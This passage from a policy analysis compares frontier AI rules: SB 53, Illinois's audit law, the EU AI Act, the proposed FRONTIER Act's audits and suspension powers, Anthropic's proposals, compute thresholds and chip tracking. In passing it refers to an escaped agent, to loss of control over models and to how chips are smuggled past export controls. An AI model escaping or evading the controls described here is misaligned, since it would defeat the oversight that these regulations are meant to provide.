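Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third law in July 2026. It closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes, and adds stronger duties on internal whistleblowing. More significantly, it requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this duty starts only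 in January 2028 and that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.

Earlier drafts in both of those states required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. SB 53 now requires large developers only to state to what extent they used outside evaluators.

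### Whether disclosure is enough

Anthropic supported all three state laws, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now considers them inadequate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argues that transparency was the right request in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law written then, he argues, might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He believes the situation changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of software vulnerabilities. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, so he now wants binding rules like those for aircraft.

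The text of SB 53 supports the complaint. An attorney general can penalise a company for a late report or a false statement, but no official can act against a company that describes a dangerous model honestly, follows a weak framework and releases the model anyway. Disclosure prevents harm only if others, such as customers, investors, journalists or a legislature, respond to it, and most incident reports will not reach them. The state laws other than Illinois's also have the weakness that Curl and Rozenshtein identified, because no outsider routinely checks that a company's practices match its documents.

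Defenders of disclosure have some good replies. The California legislature observed in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The law turns those promises into duties, so a company can no longer quietly drop one. The legislature also expected incident reports to give the government time to respond, and said that later laws might have to cover smaller companies. Defenders also have a political reply, since CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while the moderate ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law.

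Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking them. The plan to learn first and legislate later works only if legislators can keep up, and Amodei thinks current policy is already at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic is not neutral on this, since it already tests its models and could afford compulsory tests more easily than many competitors, though it would also be subject to the rules it proposes.

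### The EU's duties above 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of the American states'. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings stricter duties (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers risky enough. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk.

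Article 55 of the Act then sets four duties. The company must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering. A Code of Practice explains these duties in more detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply.

The EU rules differ from SB 53 mainly in requiring companies to reduce risks. California makes a company explain how it handles risk and follow that explanation, whereas the Commission can object that the company has not done enough. The EU rules also cover more kinds of harm. CSIS lists large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental damage, while the American laws concentrate on mass casualties and very large losses. But the Act itself does not require evaluation by outsiders,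 so Illinois is stricter on this point.

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission can now evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has no authority over a data centre in Texas, but a developer there must still meet its requirements to serve European customers.

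### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

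The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers for developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and companies in them must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
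|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The bill improves on SB 53. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model and any theft of its weights, whether or not someone was hurt, so the escaped agent in the earlier example would almost certainly have to be reported. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer write them entirely on their own terms. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day counts as a new violation.

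Large and very large developers would face different kinds of inspection. The yearly auditor would check whether the company did what its framework promised. The licensed organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough in the first place, including for models that the company uses only internally. It would do so as follows:

1. The organisation gets access to the company's records, staff and systems, and sends its findings to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.
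2. The company has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults.
3. The organisation has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the findings, the company sends its response and that opinion to the Under Secretary. It must also publish the findings, with any redactions.

If the organisation decides at any point that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The bill lists no penalty for a company that rejects the recommended corrections, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

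"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is an unusual standard for safety. A verification organisation could in principle accept a real chance of thousands of deaths if it expected the model to save more people. Its estimate of the benefits would matter as much as its estimate of the danger, and it would depend on the company for much of the evidence on both.

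The company would also choose and pay the organisation that judges it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that competition would reward organisations that are fast, competent and cheap. It might equally reward lenient ones. To prevent this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest, a yearly government study of the market, and a duty to revoke an organisation's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. But the bill also makes licensed organisations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so a merely careless organisation would risk only its licence and reputation.

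King identifies two other weaknesses. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion without counting as a very large developer, because the definition also requires more than $5 billion in revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 FLOP threshold but could not lower it to keep up with better algorithms. King would let the Under Secretary move it in either direction and would also cover models that score highly enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

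### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to frontier developers of any size.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem, but without warning if there was no time. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. By then the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Together, the two orders could stop a company for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. Violations would cost up to $10 million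 a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Until the Secretary issued a final order, a company could bring only constitutional claims in court. A court could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. But the company would get written reasons, access to the government's evidence and a statement of what it must do to have the order lifted.

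The bill leaves unclear how close a disaster must be before the Secretary can suspend a model. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a distant disaster, so a Secretary could suspend a model that might cause harm years later. Courts might well prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

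The other question is whether the Secretary can stop a training run before it begins. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company could argue that a new model is not a frontier model until its run has passed that total, so the Secretary cannot suspend the run earlier. If the argument succeeded, the government could halt a large run partway through but could not prevent it from starting.

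The same part of the bill would limit what the government can already do. It makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could therefore go to court if officials informally blocked releases in the way Americans for Responsible Innovation described. However, the clause would not apply if officials gave a different reason. In June 2026 the government used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it could probably defend a similar directive by citing trade or espionage.

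The related idea of requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely has lost support in the states. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included this requirement. CSIS describes the "kill switch" as one of the bill's most controversial parts and found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary order a company to stop using a model but would not separately require the company to build and test a way to do so.

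### What would happen to the state laws

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan first published a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Its preemption clause would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. States could still have regulated how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

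The FRONTIER Act would still preempt state law, but more narrowly. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risks. They could still pass laws on AI use, child protection and their own purchases of AI systems, along with general laws that do not target developers. Because the clause covers only those three areas, a state could apparently pass other rules on development, perhaps even a licensing law, as long as it did not rely on audits or certificates.

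The three state laws would probably not survive, because the clause bars states from moves to "adopt or enforce" such laws, which covers existing obligations despite the word "new". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's, but it is permanent because the Act omits the three-year limit.

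Most companies would have stricter duties under the federal bill than under SB 53, but some would have lighter ones. For example, a developer that had $600 million in revenue last year and spent $800 million on AI development over three years counts as large in California, but it would be in the lowest federal tier and would not have to publish a safety framework. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but companies would have a year to publish their first frameworks. During that year, the largest developers might have no enforceable duty to publish one under either state or federal law.

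The Great American AI Act included protections for whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act has none. California's protections might survive preemption, because the federal clause covers disclosure by developers, not by their employees. An employee in a state without such a law could rely only on general employment law.

### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei's June 2026 framework would let the government intervene earlier than the FRONTIER Act does. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's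 release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

An "unacceptable" risk is an easier standard for the government to meet than an "imminent" one, and it would apply before the public could use the model. But the June proposal gives the government power only over release, so a company could still train a model that failed the tests and use it internally, for example to do AI research. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use.

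In October 2026, Politico published a later, milder draft, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act before a court reviews the decision, which could matter a great deal if a model were already attacking computer networks. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

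On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, undergo outside tests and let evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training as well as releases. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

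The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. It would give evaluators time to examine a model before it contributed to its successor, and would allow at most four to six such steps a year even if training took no time. Congress would have to decide how a regulator measures "much stronger". Without a good measure, a company could make many small improvements and never have to wait.

The outline comes close to licensing because it gives officials power over training. But training could go ahead unless officials objected, which the Center for AI Policy's bill would not allow. An understaffed agency would therefore tend to let dangerous models through rather than hold up safe ones.

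### One training run under six sets of rules

A hypothetical company had $2 billion in revenue last year and plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has 100,000 H100s, which at 50% utilisation would finish the run in about 69 days. Renting them for that time at $2 an hour each would cost about $330 million. Over the past 36 months, the company has earned $2.9 billion and spent $4 billion on AI development. It sells its models in the EU.

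| Rules | What the company must do | Can the authorities stop the run or the model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessments at release; report incidents within 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission; test the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | They can restrict the model's sale in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Register; publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimums; hire a yearly auditor; report incidents within 72 hours | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
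| Amodei's outline | Assess risks; submit to outside tests; admit evaluators | Yes, if the training is too risky |
| *A Narrow Path* | Get a licence; use no more than about 10,000 H100s | Yes, by refusing the licence |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement | Cancel the run | Yes, the run is illegal |

SB 53 would hardly affect the company's schedule. The company could start training at once, and its first deadline tied to this model would be the report at release. The run would pass the EU's much lower threshold in a little over two days. The company knows this in advance, so it should notify the Commission before training starts. If the company failed to publish a required document, California could fine it up to $1 million. The maximum EU fine would be $60 million, or 3% of the company's revenue, and under the FRONTIER Act a violation that lasted 60 days could cost as much.

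The company's tier under the FRONTIER Act depends more on its finances than on the training run. With these figures it is a large developer, so an auditor would check that it followed its framework, but no licensed organisation would judge whether its safeguards were adequate. If it had earned $2 billion in each of the three years and spent $10 billion, it would be a very large developer and would need a licensed organisation's judgement for the same model. If it had spent less than $1 billion, it would only have to publish a report at release and report incidents.

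Under Amodei's outline, if the finished model was much stronger than its predecessor, the company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days, about as long as the training took, before using it to help build the next one. The outline is meant for frontier labs, and a law would have to specify whether a company of this size counts as one.

*A Narrow Path* would allow a run of this size, which is below its cap of 10^27 FLOP. But its limit on computing speed would force the company to use only a tenth of its chips, so training would take almost two years instead of 69 days. Under the institute's agreement, the run would be 300 times the legal maximum of 10^24 FLOP, which the company's cluster would reach in less than six hours.

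## Technical studies of training compute as a measure of danger

Most of these laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models to cover. That works only if large training runs produce the dangerous models and small ones do not. This assumption was reasonable in 2023, but developers have since learned to build more capable models with the same compute. They also use a larger share of their compute after the main training run, or while people are using the model.

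### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the early case for using training compute as a measure of danger in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers train it with more compute. Models with lower error can usually do more, and a more capable model can cause more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People also rely more on capable models, so failures do more harm.

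Compute also has practical advantages. A company has to budget for chips before training, so it knows roughly how much compute a run will use. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Large runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler also thought the measure was hard to cheat, because a developer who cut compute to stay under a threshold would normally get a weaker and therefore safer model.

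They considered compute a crude proxy for ability and a cruder one for risk, and wanted regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. Belfield similarly says his own proposals would be much less compelling if scaling laws failed or algorithms improved significantly.

The link between compute and ability is still strong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and finds that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount of ability. GPT-6 Astra, trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, had the highest overall score on a similar index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. But it scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

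### How fast the required compute falls

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a simple relation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b is the quality of a developer's methods and data. The central estimates are that k is 0.168 and that b rises by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability one year later with ln(training compute) reduced by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. This divides the compute needed by e^1.77, or about 6.

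The same numbers give a rough idea of how much a cap could achieve. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the extra compute adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units of capability a year, slightly less than better methods add. A cap would stop that gain without directly affecting the gains from better methods.

Other estimates of the yearly fall differ widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that gives a factor of two to six. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about three from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but this is only indirect evidence about training. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a factor of only about 1.6 when the data and model size stay the same.

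At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match an ability someone else has already reached halves every two months. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it first, and the estimate also depends on weights that the author chose by judgement.

Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, reviews the evidence on how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. His best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The ranges in the studies he collected run from 1.1 to 300. He considers the data poor because companies often keep training compute secret and tune their models to do well on tests. Still, several methods agree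 that the required compute falls severalfold each year.

If the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a limit must be divided by r^t after t years to cover the same ability. If r is 3, a limit of 10^26 FLOP must fall to 10^26 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, after four years. The table shows the new limit for other rates and the number of H100s needed to complete a run at that limit in 100 days, at 50% utilisation. A run at the original limit would need about 23,000.

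| Yearly fall in required compute | Limit after four years (FLOP) | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3,500 |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 290 |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 7.7 × 10^22 | 18 |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 10^22 | 2 or 3 |
| 60× (MIRI) | 7.7 × 10^18 | 1, for about four hours |

The last row extends a short trend much further than the data justify. But even if the number of chips fell only threefold a year, it would drop below 10,000 in a little over nine months. Hidden clusters become much harder to find below that size.

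### Whether a cap would slow better methods

A cap might also slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer model designs at different training sizes. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 could come from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers from this that efficiency would have improved much less if training runs had not grown.

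This is encouraging for supporters of a cap, but the evidence is thin. As Ho points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the results for modern models depend on extending the curve to 10^23, a factor of 100,000. He also thinks much of the progress came from better data. Developers can get such data through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Under a cap, developers could still distil the large models that already exist.

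In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably need to restrict research as well as lower the cap on training compute to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and takes its draft treaty as his starting point. He would ideally restrict only research that increases general ability, and suggests officials could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work. These measures would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. If a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks regulation through compute would probably become infeasible.

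### Reinforcement learning

Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then improve it through post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful kinds of answers more likely. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Heim and Koessler therefore advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, even though they knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

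That advice is now out of date. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased pre-training compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and then another tenfold for GPT-4.5, which it soon retired. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

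Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop with an illustrative budget. A company that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with only $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. This undermines Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model.

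SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, a rule that counted only pre-training compute would have treated them all as equally dangerous, despite 18 months of progress.

Companies that have never pre-trained a frontier model can use the same approach. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built Composer 1.5 on the same pre-trained model as the previous version but used 20 times more reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training took more compute than pre-training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from an open model and used 85% of the total compute for further training. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

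If a company downloads a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train and, like Cursor, devotes 85% of the total training compute to further training, the total is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The new model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP if the law counts all training, but not if it counts only pre-training. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning, and a recital in the EU's AI Act includes post-training and the creation of synthetic data before release, so both laws avoid the worst form of this problem.

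Anyone who sets a compute threshold still has to define which compute counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to include compute used to test an experimental technique that did not improve the model. If a model keeps learning after release, the compute that customers use might count as training too. A company close to a threshold has an incentive to choose whichever counting method gives the lowest total.

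FLOP totals also understate how much chip time goes into reinforcement learning. Chips spend much of that stage generating answers, which uses them less efficiently. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, a company that moved $100 million of chip time from pre-training to reinforcement learning would halve the FLOP it had to declare for that money.

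Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the move to smaller training runs would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra's compute total suggests this was right. A compute threshold can therefore still identify the largest models, but it is less reliable for the models just behind them, which may be almost as capable.

### Compute used after training

A trained model can use more compute when it runs, a stage called inference, to reason for longer before it answers or to make many attempts and keep the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order do not take inference into account. In his hypothetical example, an ability needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that compensates with more inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan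 raise a related problem, that hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model.

Heavy inference also needs chips. Barnett points out that if a dangerous ability required enough chips, people could use it only on large clusters, which regulators might already be monitoring. That protection would probably not last long. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 now would cost $100 to $400 in two years.

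Legislators could regulate inference directly, but that would take more than adding a second number to a law. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15. He considers none of them adequate against a state that runs its own models. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model, and monitoring individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

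### A first filter and other triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote for Governor Newsom in June 2025, concludes that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". If legislators use thresholds at all, these may work best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. Some commenters on the draft thought compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but all acknowledged that they have significant flaws. Ansari also favours compute as a filter, as do Heim and Koessler.

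A filter can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful, because a second check follows. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to test it and perhaps write a report, and can then carry on. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, since it may never be checked.

The California group compares possible triggers by when their values become known, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can check them.

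| Trigger | When the value is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses capable models that took little compute |
| Tested abilities | During or after training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Number of users | After release | Misses models used only inside a company |
| Revenue or research spending | Usually before training | Misses small developers and cheap copies |

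A model's tested abilities are closest to what legislators care about, but test results come too late for a law to require precautions during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that basing legal requirements on test results would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill deals with this by using compute to determine who must test and the test results to determine who needs a permit.

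Opinions differ more on company size. The California group advises against ordinary measures such as the number of employees. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, has trained very influential models, while a large firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, would exclude the large firm but might also miss a company like DeepSeek. Usefully, it also covers work outside the final training run, which is substantial. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

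Spending thresholds go out of date too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If only 25% of the later figure was for research, Anthropic would now pass the $1 billion threshold in less than six weeks. As spending grows, more companies will join the leading ones above a fixed threshold.

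Existing laws combine compute with other triggers in two ways. SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, which spares small firms but also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model. The EU presumes systemic risk above its compute threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it for other reasons, such as their test results or number of users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. The EU's approach can reach a small but dangerous model, but it gives officials more discretion.

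### An outdated number in a disclosure law

A fixed compute threshold in a disclosure law gradually covers too many models. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The first known model to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models at that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

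As a result, ordinary developers face extra paperwork and regulators give less attention to the riskiest models. France and Germany have pressed the European Commission to raise its threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supports revising the threshold and giving companies a way to contest a model's classification. The Commission had not committed to an update in April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

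A fixed threshold also misses efficient models below it, so the public loses information that might have given early warning. But the largest developers will probably keep training models above the threshold and so keep reporting, and a legislature can extend the law later. Advocates of disclosure can therefore accept a fixed threshold for a few years, especially if officials can add smaller models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities.

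### An outdated number in a cap

A fixed cap becomes too weak as training methods improve, and this is much harder to correct once someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that the weights of leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and that a government may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Regulators would therefore have to lower the cap before anyone trained such a model, without knowing how fast methods were improving.

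If regulators lower the cap threefold a year while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold a year, the cap will be about 11 times too high after two years. If they make the opposite mistake, it will be about 11 times too low and will prohibit harmless work. Regular tests of small models would help them choose a rate, but a cap has no second check to correct its errors. A large video generator would exceed the cap just as a hacking system of the same size would, and both would be prohibited unless the law made an exception. Advocates who want a cap to last therefore also need to ask for a power to lower it and probably for limits on research, which is a considerably larger request than a single number.

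The FRONTIER Act would use the same compute threshold for disclosure and for emergency powers. A threshold that officials can only raise is reasonable for reports but not for the power to suspend a dangerous model. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP two years later using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the original model but not the new one.

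## Engineering studies of tracking GPUs

Licences and caps depend on finding undeclared training runs, and the clearest sign of such a run is a large group of chips in one place. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if officials can't find hidden sites, they monitor only the compute that owners choose to show them.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored sites, finding chips that people already own, and making sure nobody uses a monitored chip for a forbidden run. They think known methods could handle new chips and monitored chips, at least technically. The main weakness is hidden chips, which become harder to find as the forbidden runs get smaller.

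### From the factory to the training run

Someone could keep a record at each step in making and installing an H100 chip. Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor. TSMC uses machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. The processor then goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. Other firms build the chips into servers, which a cloud company or another buyer installs in a data centre.

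| Step | What someone could record | Who could record it | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Processors made, and for which customer | TSMC, or inspectors in its factories | Outside inspection is a proposal |
| Packaging | An identity for each finished chip | Packaging firms and memory makers | A shared registry is a proposal |
| Export and sale | Buyer, destination and end user | Sellers and the US Commerce Department | The most advanced chips need export licences |
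| Data centre | Location and current operator | Operators, auditors or software | Some inspections, and software on some chips |
| Workload | Compute used and kind of work | Cloud companies, inspectors or the chip itself | Cloud companies can measure use; most other checks are designs |

Tracking usually fails between the sale and the data centre. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of GPUs and others 10,000. Servers containing advanced Nvidia chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the server maker Gigabyte said in November 2026 that it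 had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

A chip registry would list every chip with its owner and location. If a seller reported shipping 5,000 chips to a data centre and the operator reported installing 3,000, officials would know which 2,000 to look for. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), has a global registry of the compute supply instead, along with identity checks on buyers.

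### The few firms that make advanced chips

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and no other firm can match its scale and quality in the packaging that AI chips need. ASML is the sole supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore cover world production by visiting a small number of plants.

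Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true for some years. A government could not secretly build a factory for frontier chips today because such a factory is too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Lower caps do not weaken this kind of tracking much, since officials would follow each chip regardless of the size of its cluster.

A manufacturer can count every chip and still not know who the real customer is. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of security in chip factories, concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, carried out by neutral outside bodies and strictest for the most critical chips.

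This concentration also means that the United States could not run a complete registry without the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, but acknowledge that these may stop a scheme before any technical limit does.

### Chips that nobody has located

A registry that started next year would not contain the chips that companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to estimate how many of these chips are unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

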